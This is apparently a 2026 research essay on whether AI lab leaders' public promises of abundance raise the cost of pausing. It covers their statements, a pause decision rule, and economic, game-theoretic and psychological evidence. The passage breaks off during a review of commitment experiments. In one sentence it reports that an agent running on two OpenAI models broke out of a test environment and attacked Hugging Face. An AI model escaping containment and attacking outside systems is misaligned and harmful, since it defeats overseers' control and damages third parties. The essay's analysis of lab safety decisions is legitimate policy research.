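# Do public promises of AI abundance make it harder for a lab to pause?

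## What was promised and what a pause would mean

A handful of companies, usually called labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. Their leaders have spent years telling the public that AI will cure diseases, speed up economic growth and spread wealth widely. The labs also say that they would slow down or hold back a model that turned out to be dangerous. These positions may conflict. Investors, suppliers, governments and voters may have made plans based on the promises, and a lab that stopped work would then disappoint them. It is fairly hard to establish empirically whether this happens and how much it matters compared with the other pressures on a lab.

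An abundance promise is a public statement by a lab or its leaders that its AI will greatly increase wealth, health or growth. "Promise" is a loose term, since most of the speakers hedge.

### The promises

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, posted on 16 March 2021, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2021) predicted that AI would create "phenomenal wealth" and push the price of many kinds of labour toward zero. The title refers to the decades in which computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years, and Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price at that pace. He also calculated that a new tax could provide each of 250 million American adults with about $13,500 a year within a decade. US companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double in ten years, took off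 15% for the effect of the tax, and taxed the rest at 2.5% a year, which yields roughly $3.4 trillion. This payment depends entirely on Congress passing the tax and very little on AI, since companies had doubled in value per decade without it, though Altman added that faster growth from AI could make the payment much larger. He also called the coming changes "unstoppable", which is awkward because his company might one day need to stop.

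In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Altman predicted that systems that find novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026 and that robots that do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He did not hedge his most distant prediction, that in the 2030s intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant". But he proposed solving alignment, meaning getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Read literally, that order is a reason to wait if alignment runs late. A year later he sounded even surer. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported a July interview in which he placed the world "in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans, and expected the result to be "hugely positive". The interview came out soon after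 an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed and most carefully hedged promise. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, and that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries. He thought AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, but doubted a hundredfold gain because experiments on cells and animals take time that intelligence can't eliminate. The results he listed included cuts of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases, prevention or treatment of nearly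 all natural infectious disease, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He called 20% annual economic growth in poor countries a "dream scenario".

Amodei's timeline for the list would begin only once "powerful AI" existed, by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and running as millions of copies. He thought this could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He also warned that the list rested on no rigorous methodology and "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He said he usually talked little about benefits because AI companies that praise AI "can come off like propagandists".

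Caveats like these are easily lost when a promise is repeated. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) repeated the prediction of a "compressed 21st century", though its writer admitted to not having finished the essay. Amodei later shortened the promise himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay that mainly argues for slowing AI down, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", create abundance and "usher in a renaissance of democracy and freedom". This version omits the starting condition and counts from the present. The deadline has not changed, however. In 2024 he had put the fast case 7 to 12 years away, and both estimates give a date between 2031 and 2036. His claim about democracy is stronger than in 2024, when he saw "no strong reason" to think that AI would by its nature favour democracy and peace. *Anthropic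 CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) repeated the short version for Fox Business readers, also in September 2026.

Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now its chair and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*). In an April 2025 interview, he said the end of disease was within reach in the next decade and spoke of "radical abundance", the elimination of scarcity (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). He told Wired that this abundance would come "If everything goes well", a phrase Fortune (2025) repeated. By August 2025 he was saying the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse,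 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). He expects a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*).

Elon Musk, whose companies include the carmaker Tesla and a rival AI lab, has made the most far-reaching predictions about money. He expects work to become optional in 10 to 20 years and saving to become unnecessary, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an audience money "will stop being relevant" in the long run. On 17 April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque, in a post that Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reprinted and disputed. He argued that the cheques would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce goods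 much faster than the money supply grew.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes abundance almost for granted. His letter of 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence* (Zuckerberg, 2025), called the rest of the decade "the decisive period" and offered "personal superintelligence that empowers everyone". *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’* (Jackson, 2025) quotes a line in which he ranks this personal empowerment above "the abundance produced by AI".

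### Forecasts, sales claims and undertakings

How far a statement could bind a lab depends on what kind of statement it is, and a useful test is who could penalize the speaker if what was said doesn't happen. A forecast describes what the speaker expects, and the speaker loses some credibility if it is wrong. A sales claim is meant to get something from the listener, such as an investor's money or a government's permission or help. An undertaking is an obligation that someone else can enforce, such as a loan or a compute commitment (a contract to buy computing capacity for years ahead).

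By that test, none of the abundance promises listed above is an undertaking; nobody is obliged to pay an American adult $13,500, for example. Amodei's essay of September 2026 does contain a firm pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, but it concerns safety rather than cures.

Forecasts and sales claims are harder to tell apart, because the same sentence can be both. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". That is a claim about how AI models improve with computing power and data, but it would also appeal to investors. Critics have emphasized the second reading. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "pitches", and puts the readership of his 2025 essay at nearly 600,000. In *The Dream of a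 Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay but objected that he was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine.

The timing of these statements is weak evidence that they are aimed at investors. Zuckerberg set out his vision on the day Meta reported its quarterly results, and the shares soared (Gerut, 2025, *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision that outperformed Q2 expectations*). But the results had also beaten expectations, so the vision may have added nothing. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, though investors had probably been talking to the company well before the essay appeared. Since the essay was a warning, this example suggests that the claim that AI will be enormously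 powerful attracts investors whether the speaker sounds hopeful or frightened.

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis runs alongside his Google work, is the clearest case of a company raising money before it has results. In February 2026 it hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year, Lichtenberg reported. In November it raised $5 billion with the stated aim of ending all disease, and the drug maker Merck became a partner, though the company had not yet tested a drug in humans, according to *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026), from the Dutch news site WATTBA. Even here, investors may have cared more about the company's scientific record than about that aim.

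If promises of abundance do constrain a lab, it is because people act on them. For example, a forecast attracts an investor, whose money pays for a data centre that comes with legally enforceable contracts.

### What a lab could pause

A pause is a deliberate stop, for safety, in the training, internal use or release of a model. The word covers actions with very different costs:

- A lab can delay a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Outsiders seldom know the planned date, so few of them would notice. The cost is computers that stand idle or do less valuable work.
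- It can stop a run that has already begun. By then it has spent money on the run, and staff may have seen promising early results.
- It can limit internal use, keeping its own staff away from a finished model or restricting what they do with it. This matters more than it used to. Amodei attributes the speed-up since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, so a lab that locks away its best model also slows its own research. Customers see no change.
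- It can withhold a model from some or all users. This is the pause that customers and investors feel most directly. It can be partial: Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025 also said that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", a passage that Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read as a possible retreat from publishing models for anyone to download.

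Pacing, the labs' own word in 2026, means slowing the rate at which models become more capable without stopping development. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The promises make some of these actions harder than others. Someone who has forecast cures by 2036 can withhold a model for three months without giving up the forecast. An open-ended halt in training is harder to reconcile with it, because the forecast assumes continued progress. An investor who paid for next year's revenue may have the opposite concern, since a withheld release hurts at once and a delayed training run hurts later, if at all. Large promises with distant dates leave a lab more room to pause than modest promises due soon.

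### The causal question

Would a lab that had promised less, but was otherwise the same, find it cheaper to pause?

"Otherwise the same" here means the same before the promises are made. Two copies of one lab might have the same staff, technology, rivals and private beliefs in 2021, but the head of one publishes essays about universal wealth while the head of the other talks about useful software. By 2026 the first lab may have raised more money, signed larger contracts and gained more allies in government. Those differences are effects of the promises, so they belong in the answer. Requiring the two labs to have equal debts in 2026 as well would exclude the most important way promises could matter, and would leave only embarrassment and lost trust. The question is also about how hard it is to pause, which is separate from whether a lab does. A lab may pause even when it is very difficult,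 or decline a pause that would have been easy.

Promises of abundance could even make it easier for a lab to pause. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he focuses on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. A leader who expects so good a future has a reason to protect it by waiting, and an audience that shares the belief might forgive the delay.

Three other explanations would produce reluctance to pause even in a lab that had promised nothing. One is fear of competitors. The New Republic says that if a lab tried to stop, its employees would leave for rivals and China would carry on regardless. Amodei likewise argues that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A lab's attitude to a joint pause would help to distinguish this explanation from the others. If rivals are the problem, the lab should find a pause much easier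 to accept when all of them join, even though a joint pause would leave every abundance promise just as unfulfilled as a solitary one.

A lab would owe large bills even if its leaders made no public promises, because training a leading model takes enormous computing capacity that the lab must rent or build. Axios' *AI's anything-goes moment*, from July 2025, put the expected AI spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at more than $300 billion for that year. Only the spending that the promises made possible helps show whether they make a pause harder, and the total doesn't reveal how much that is. Axios did link the spending to the rhetoric, writing that the industry had gotten everything it had asked for and had reached "put up or shut up" time.

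Sincere belief that delay leads to more deaths is the hardest of the three to separate from the promises, because it would cause both the promises and the reluctance to pause. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. A person with that history who expects AI to cure most diseases would dislike delay even if he had never made that prediction publicly. But the belief does not settle whether he would support a pause, since in the same essay he argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He also says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, so a lab would have had no good use for the extra time.

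No one can yet prove directly whether promises of abundance make it harder for a lab to pause. There are only a few leading labs, nearly all their heads have made such promises, and the promises grew over the same years as the spending, the rivalry and the models' abilities. There is no silent lab to compare them with. Labs decide about training in private, and a pause that executives considered and rejected usually leaves no public record. The available evidence is indirect and includes theories of how public statements make it harder to back down, experiments on people who make commitments in front of others, and data on companies that announce targets. Engineers and scientists in other fields have sometimes continued despite warnings and sometimes halted despite large promises. The labs' safety policies, contracts and dealings with governments also provide evidence, and in 2026 some labs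 began to slow down.

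## Theory: how a promise could raise the cost of stopping

A lab that is deciding whether to pause has to weigh the harm it might prevent against several costs. A simple rule helps to show where a promise of abundance enters the decision. The lab pauses if

pL > D + K + R + A

- p is the chance that the pause averts a harm. It is lower than the chance that the model is dangerous, because the lab must also find the fault and fix it in the time available. If a model has a 40% chance of being dangerous and the pause has a 25% chance of putting that right, p is 10%.
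- L is the size of the harm as the lab counts it. A lab that cares only about its shareholders will leave out most of the damage to everyone else.
- D is the loss from receiving revenue later.
- K is the bills that continue during the pause, such as salaries and rent on data centres.
- R is the ground lost to rivals.
- A is the penalty for disappointing people who relied on the promise.

Put another way, the lab pauses when p is greater than (D + K + R + A)/L. A lab might put L at $200 billion, and D, K and R together at $18 billion. If A is zero, it pauses when p is above 9%. If A is $10 billion, p has to be above 14%. A warning that puts p at 12% would stop the lab if it faced no penalty, but not if the penalty were $10 billion.

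No lab could estimate these numbers with much confidence, and its leaders may disagree about p by a factor of ten. But the rule separates the ways a promise can matter. The promise changes A directly, because people can rely on it only once it has been made. It changes D and K by attracting money. A lab that raises more will usually build, sell and owe more, so a stop interrupts more revenue and leaves larger bills. The promise may also change R if talk of an enormous market brings in more competitors.

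The cost of stopping also depends on the kind of pause. A lab that quietly delays a training run mainly incurs K and R. Withholding a finished model adds D and probably most of A, because outsiders can see what the lab did.

### Audiences that remember a promise

The idea behind A comes from the study of war threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled an international crisis as a contest of endurance in which either side's leader can at any time attack, raise the stakes or give way. A leader who gives way faces an audience cost, a penalty from the people watching at home, which rises as the public confrontation goes on. A threat that would be embarrassing to abandon is easier to believe, so each side can learn whether the other would really rather fight than settle.

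Fearon's theory fits AI labs only partly. A leader who backs down from a threat plainly contradicts it, but a lab that forecasts cures by 2036 can delay briefly without contradicting its forecast. Voters can also remove a president, whereas the investors, customers, staff and officials who can punish a lab do so by selling shares, leaving, resigning or withdrawing favours, and most of them don't act together.

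An audience may punish a leader who changes course because it dislikes inconsistency or because it wanted what the leader gave up. A hospital that expected a new model for its research would be annoyed by a delay even if no one at the lab had ever mentioned abundance. Only punishment for inconsistency is an audience cost in the strict sense, and researchers have run experiments to separate it from the other kind. The boundary for A is a little wider because a promise can also create the expectation that a delay disappoints. The hospital's annoyance belongs in A if the hospital made its plans because of the promise.

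The idea that stopping gets harder over time does carry over well. Altman's 2021 predictions reached a small audience by today's standards, and few people had made plans based on them. Each repetition since has given more people a chance to do so.

Sociologists describe how that happens in work on the sociology of expectations (see the editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, 2006). The central claim of one of the field's founding works, van Lente's thesis *Promising technology* (1993), is that people turn promises into requirements. Van Lente traced this at three scales: a research project at the Dutch company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations shaped what the researchers worked on and protected the project.

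Van Lente described the process as a promise-requirement cycle. It starts with a broad promise, which wins funding and some protection from critics. Funders and users then turn the promise into specific requirements with deadlines. They check progress against those deadlines, and the promise is strengthened, qualified or dropped accordingly. Suppose a lab says that AI will transform medicine. A health ministry sets up a programme to use it, the programme needs a model that can read patient records by next spring, and an official has to report on whether the model arrived. At first the lab's leader risked only being wrong about a forecast, but now a six-week delay would give that official a reason to complain.

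Three case studies can show that this process happens, but they can't show how common it is, and none of them was about stopping work for safety. The cycle also allows for some failure, because funders often tolerate a gap between promise and performance, at least for a while, and promoters are used to revising their stories. *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy* (Garud, Schildt and Lant, 2014) argues that disappointment is close to inevitable for new ventures. They win support with stories that hide how uncertain the future is, so they will probably depart from their early projections, and the expectations that helped them at first then reduce their legitimacy.

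Investors may doubt a lab that says it paused for safety, even if it is telling the truth. They have seen many companies miss dates for ordinary reasons, such as a product that didn't work, and a lab in technical trouble would have a motive to give the same explanation.

### People who build on a promise

K can grow because other people expect the lab to keep going. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out. This can happen even if the government's goals haven't changed and it wasn't short-sighted, because other people have already acted on what they expected it to do, and it can't undo their actions.

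Their example is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If people were certain that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would live somewhere else. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and army engineers then put up the dams. Only a law against building would prevent this.

In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version of the problem, what people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. A planner who fixes the second-period policy in advance considers how it will affect first-period behaviour, while one who waits until the second period ignores that effect because the behaviour has already happened. The two planners choose the same policy only if the later policy has no influence on what people do earlier, or if what they do earlier makes no difference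 to society.

A pause commitment, meaning a written statement of the conditions under which a lab would pause or withhold a model, can fail for this reason. In the earlier example, the lab has an L of $200 billion and costs of $18 billion. Suppose that $3 billion of those costs is K, and that the lab announces it will pause if p exceeds 10%. A supplier that believes the announcement will hesitate to build a data centre that only this lab can use, and may instead offer capacity that it could rent to others. K then stays at $3 billion and the lab pauses above 9%, which keeps its commitment. A supplier that has heard only about abundance builds the specialised data centre and gets a contract with fixed payments. If that raises K to $13 billion, the lab's actual threshold becomes 14%, so it breaks its commitment and carries on when a warning raises p to 12%. In both cases, the supplier's belief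 about whether the lab would pause proves correct partly because the supplier acted on it.

On this account, the promise makes a pause harder years before any warning arrives, even if the lab's leaders are sincere when they write the pause commitment. This suggests that the remedy must also come early. A lab could insist on contracts that let it suspend payments, or a government could require a pause under stated conditions, which would serve the same purpose as the law against building on the flood plain.

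Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, is a reason not to dismiss the interests of people who relied on a promise. Once an invention exists, society would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy it, but doing so would discourage future inventors. Similarly, a lab that let its investors down whenever it was convenient would find it harder to raise money later, including money for safety research. Some penalty for breaking promises is therefore useful, even though it makes it harder for a lab to stop when it has a good reason to.

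### Ground that a lab can't win back

The size of R depends on whether the lab can catch up after the pause. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies markets with increasing returns, where a technology improves as more people adopt it. For example, a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same gauge, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* notes.

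In a small version of the model, half of all buyers prefer product X by ten points and the other half prefer product Y by ten points. Each sale makes that product worth one point more to later buyers. The buyers arrive in random order, and at first each chooses their favourite. Eventually chance puts one product more than ten sales ahead. From then on, even buyers who preferred the other product choose the leader, and its rival never sells again. This is lock-in, a state in which changing course is much harder than it was at the start because others have built on the earlier choice. Arthur found that the winning technology may not be the most efficient one and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

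Promises can matter here because buyers look ahead. Arthur also found that sensible expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse, because people adopt the product they expect to win. A lab head who persuades software developers that the lab's AI will soon run much of the economy gives them a reason to build on it now.

If two labs are nearly level and customers are choosing between them this month, a six-week pause could cost a lab far more than six weeks of sales. A lab that is well ahead would lose fairly little by pausing because of lock-in: its customers have built their software around its models and won't leave over a short delay. It isn't clear how strong these effects are in AI. A person who only asks a chatbot questions can switch in minutes, while a company that has connected a model to its records and trained its staff to use it will take longer.

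Research may produce stronger increasing returns than customers do. A lab that uses its best model to build the next one, as Amodei describes, slows down if it stops using that model, while a rival that keeps going speeds up. This would make R large with or without promises, which supports the view that competition is the main obstacle to a pause and that promises add to it mostly by drawing in more rivals and money.

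### What investors take a pause to mean

D looks like the easiest term to calculate. A standard formula gives the value today of a company whose cash flow grows at a constant rate forever:

V = C/(r − g)

C is the cash that the company will produce next year, r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the yearly growth rate of that cash. An invented lab with C of $20 billion, r of 10% and g of 8% is worth C/(r − g), which is 20/0.02, or $1,000 billion. A more modest company has the same C and r, but investors expect its cash flow to grow by only 3% a year.

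| | Investors expect 8% growth | Investors expect 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $1,000bn | $286bn |
| Loss if all cash arrives six weeks late | $11bn (1%) | $3bn (1%) |
| Loss if all cash arrives a year late | $91bn (9%) | $26bn (9%) |
| Loss if expected growth falls by one point | $333bn (33%) | $36bn (12.5%) |

A delay costs both companies the same share of their value, because investors discount the same cash for a little longer. A fall in expected growth does much more damage to the lab that is expected to grow faster, because most of its value lies in distant years. A year-long pause reduces that lab's value about as much as a fall in expected growth from 8% to 7.8%. A six-week pause is equivalent to a fall of about 0.02 percentage points.

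So how investors interpret a pause can matter more than its length. If they thought there was even a 1-in-30 chance that a six-week pause meant 7% growth, their doubts would cost as much as the delay. In the rule, the delay is D and the doubts belong in A. If the lab also has bills of $26 billion a year, K is $3 billion for six weeks. If R is $4 billion, then D, K and R add up to the $18 billion that gave a threshold of 9% when L was $200 billion. If investors then give the bad interpretation a 10% chance, A becomes $33 billion and the threshold rises to 26%.

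The example exaggerates in some ways. No company grows by 8% forever, and a lab that withholds a new model can keep selling its old ones, so it wouldn't lose all its revenue for six weeks. A fall in value is also a paper loss, which hurts the lab when it has to sell new shares, borrow, or keep staff who are paid largely in shares. But the difference between the two companies doesn't depend on these details. A company whose share price depends on decades of expected fast growth is more exposed to bad news about growth, and a promise of abundance is a claim about future growth.

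Investors could also take a pause as good news. If the lab says its model is too capable to release, they may conclude that growth will be 8.2%, which would raise the value by 11%. The value would rise by the same amount if they believed the pause had cut the yearly chance of a ruinous accident by 0.2 percentage points, because they would then accept a lower r. Theory alone doesn't settle which reaction is more likely, but it suggests that a lab should publish its tests and thresholds well in advance. If the lab then stops because a model failed a test it described a year earlier, investors learn something about that model's safety and little about demand for AI.

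### How promises could leave a lab free to pause

Promises of abundance bring in money that can pay for a pause. The decision rule misses this because it compares total costs and doesn't account for whether the lab can pay its bills on time. A lab with $2 billion in the bank and $3 billion of bills due over the next six weeks can't stop selling for those six weeks, whatever the value of p, unless someone lends it the difference. A lab that has raised $30 billion by promising abundance can, but only while the money is uncommitted. Once the lab has pledged it to suppliers, the promise has raised K and left little cash for a pause.

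Vague promises may barely constrain a lab, because an audience can't easily punish a leader for breaking a promise with no date or measure of success. But vagueness is risky, since listeners supply their own details. An investor may take "abundance" to mean profits by 2028, while a patient expects a treatment next year, and the lab can disappoint both without having said anything false.

An enormous and lasting benefit can also be a reason to wait, since a disaster would forfeit it, so L should include that benefit. In the valuation example, suppose L is the whole $1,000 billion. A six-week pause costs $11 billion in delay and $7 billion in bills and lost ground, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of losing everything by more than 1.8 percentage points. If the future is worth ten times as much, the cost of delay also rises tenfold, but the $7 billion stays the same and the threshold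 falls to about 1.2 points. A bigger prize therefore makes the same pause easier to justify, but only if the lab counts the whole loss and A doesn't grow as fast as the prize.

The last reason is that labs have promised caution as well as abundance, and breaking a promise of caution should carry its own audience cost, B. The lab now pauses if pL + B is greater than D + K + R + A. If staff and regulators would punish the lab for going ahead as severely as investors would punish it for stopping, A and B cancel out.

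They are unlikely to cancel in practice, because one kind of breach is much more visible. Outsiders notice when an expected model fails to appear, but they may never learn that a lab kept going after a warning that should have made it stop. Fearon's theory concerns what leaders do in front of an audience, so a decision nobody sees has no audience cost. Anything that makes a lab's tests visible to outsiders, such as the access for evaluators that Amodei pledged in September 2026, should raise B and make pausing relatively easier.

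### The argument that delay costs lives

People sometimes object to a pause on moral grounds unrelated to keeping promises. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people will die because it came late. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines how much weight this objection deserves, considering only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease.

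In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the lifespan they would get if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. That limit depends heavily on how much the technology extends life, and would be 33% if it added only 20 years. It is also only the break-even point for life expectancy. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and that allowing for such caution makes longer waits worthwhile.

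The choice for a lab is usually between launching now and launching later, so a second model lets safety work reduce the risk over time. Call the starting risk q, and let s be the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). The best time to wait is then

t = (1/s) × ln[q(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 20% that halves every year, the answer is about two years and seven months. With a starting risk of 5% it is about seven months, and with 1% the model favours launching immediately. Slow progress also shortens the wait, because there is less to wait for: if a 20% risk falls by only a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months.

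Those waits are long compared with a pause of several weeks. About 7 million people die worldwide in six weeks, which is less than 0.1% of the world's population. Even if a prompt launch would have saved all of them, a very generous assumption given how long medical trials take, a six-week pause would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of universal death by a tenth of a percentage point. The harm from delay is therefore a serious moral objection to halting for decades, but a weak one to a short pause that does some good.

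Bostrom's advice also depends on what the lab would be pausing. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best pause comes at that point and lasts from a few months to a few years. Before then he often favours hurrying, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He is relatively friendly to a lab that uses up its lead over competitors to take extra care, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he thinks the leading developers are only months apart. He also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later pause.

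The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That is fair to the first half of Bostrom's advice but less so to the second. A deeper objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom cites his own earlier work showing that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. In a discussion of the paper's forum version, he said that he would not endorse the view that excludes them, all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible one.

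For a lab that cares about patients as well as profits, the lives lost to delay are a further cost on the right-hand side of the rule, separate from A. Their number depends on what the technology can do, and it would be the same if Altman and Amodei had never written about cures. A lab that had kept quiet would face the same moral cost, but it would have no one to disappoint. If a lab had exaggerated, that cost would be smaller than its leaders claimed, but the lab would still have to answer to everyone who had believed them.

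## Experiments on people who have committed themselves in public

Nobody can observe a leading AI lab that made no promises, but an experimenter can roughly reproduce the comparison by having only some participants make a commitment. Psychologists have mostly studied whether decision makers stick with a course because they chose it. Political scientists have studied whether audiences punish a leader who backs down, which corresponds to A in the decision rule.

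### Sticking with one's own choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. The psychologist Barry Staw ran the classic test in 1976 with 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each played a financial officer at a company with two struggling divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, while others read that a different officer had chosen. They all then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or kept declining. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave more to the division funded first if they had chosen it themselves. The difference was about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. They gave the most when the division they had chosen had kept declining.

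Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. On average, participants gave these amounts, out of $20 million, to the division funded first:

| | Participant chose it | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | $11.5m | $9.0m |
| Division did badly | $8.4m | $7.0m |

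People again favoured their own choice, but the effect was a modest 0.41 standard deviations. At that size, someone who had made the first choice would give more than someone who hadn't about 61% of the time. The most striking part of Staw's result did not reappear, as participants gave less to a division that had done badly, and bad results did not make them favour their own choice more strongly. Even those who had picked the failing division gave it less than half of the new money.

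Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, a sample large enough to detect an effect about half the size of Staw's. Their participants gave more to whichever product was doing better. Unlike Staw's students, they did not write a short justification of their first choice. This difference could matter for labs, because an executive who has published essays defending a course has justified it at length. But the studies also differed in language and recruitment, so the missing justification may not explain the result. Dhanda and colleagues also tested 568 people with a story about a bet on when a bus would arrive, and responsibility for the original bet made no clear difference.

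The evidence that past spending matters is stronger. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* reports that Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already put in more money and time. Using the methods of experimental economics, Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment. Other results are mixed. Białek and colleagues cite one study in which Germans escalated and Chinese participants did not, and another in which the same people continued because of past spending in hypothetical scenarios but did the reverse when observed in a task.

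If past spending does keep people going, promises could indirectly make it harder to pause by attracting the money that a lab then spends. An executive who has put $5 billion into a training run may be reluctant to abandon it, even though the money is gone either way. That reluctance is separate from K, which covers only bills the lab still has to pay.

Responsibility may also change how people read a warning. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues (2012), participants who had started a course of action judged later information in a way that favoured reinvesting, and this bias explained part of their escalation. In the decision rule, such a bias would lower p, the estimated chance that a pause would avert a disaster. Two executives could read the same safety test, and the one who had approved the model might put p at 6% while the other put it at 12%. If the threshold for pausing were 9%,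 only the second would pause.

All these experiments concern projects that are losing money. A model that is too dangerous to release may be dangerous because it works well, so a lab's decision often resembles the top row of the table, where the investment has succeeded. Participants favoured their own choices in that case too. But the scenario included no reason, such as a risk to other people, to stop funding a successful division, so it is hard to say how they would have reacted to one.

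One possible remedy is to give different people responsibility for the first decision and the next. Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. A later test had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications. A newcomer may also feel bound by what others have invested. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A lab could give the decision about whether to pause to people who had no part in approving the model, but they might feel some of the same reluctance to stop.

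### When other people are watching

Staw varied who made the first choice, and nobody in his experiment made a public promise. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) tested the effect of an audience more directly. Participants read about a company that had completed 90% of a new product when a competitor launched a better one, and decided whether to finish the company's product or cut their losses. Some knew that another person would see their decision and could then send them more or less money, while others knew that it would stay private.

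Being watched had no detectable effect on whether the 1,589 people in the final sample continued. The best estimate was a 5% rise in the odds of continuing, but the data were consistent with anything from a 16% fall to a 32% rise. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they follow them even in private.

This result weakens one explanation of how promises could make pausing harder. If executives persist because they chose the course, the head of a lab that had promised nothing would be just as inclined to persist. But Dorison and colleagues varied only whether someone would see the decision. They did not ask anyone to promise the product to the public beforehand, so a prior promise might still have an effect.

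In their other two experiments, observers rewarded persistence, which shows why a leader might worry about an audience. In one, 429 people judged the company's chief executive. They rated one who finished the inferior product about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence than one who stopped, even though finishing it would probably waste money. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and could have been due to chance. In the other, 602 people decided how much of a small bonus to entrust to someone who had faced the same choice. They sent 60% of it to a person who had continued and 47% to a person who had stopped.

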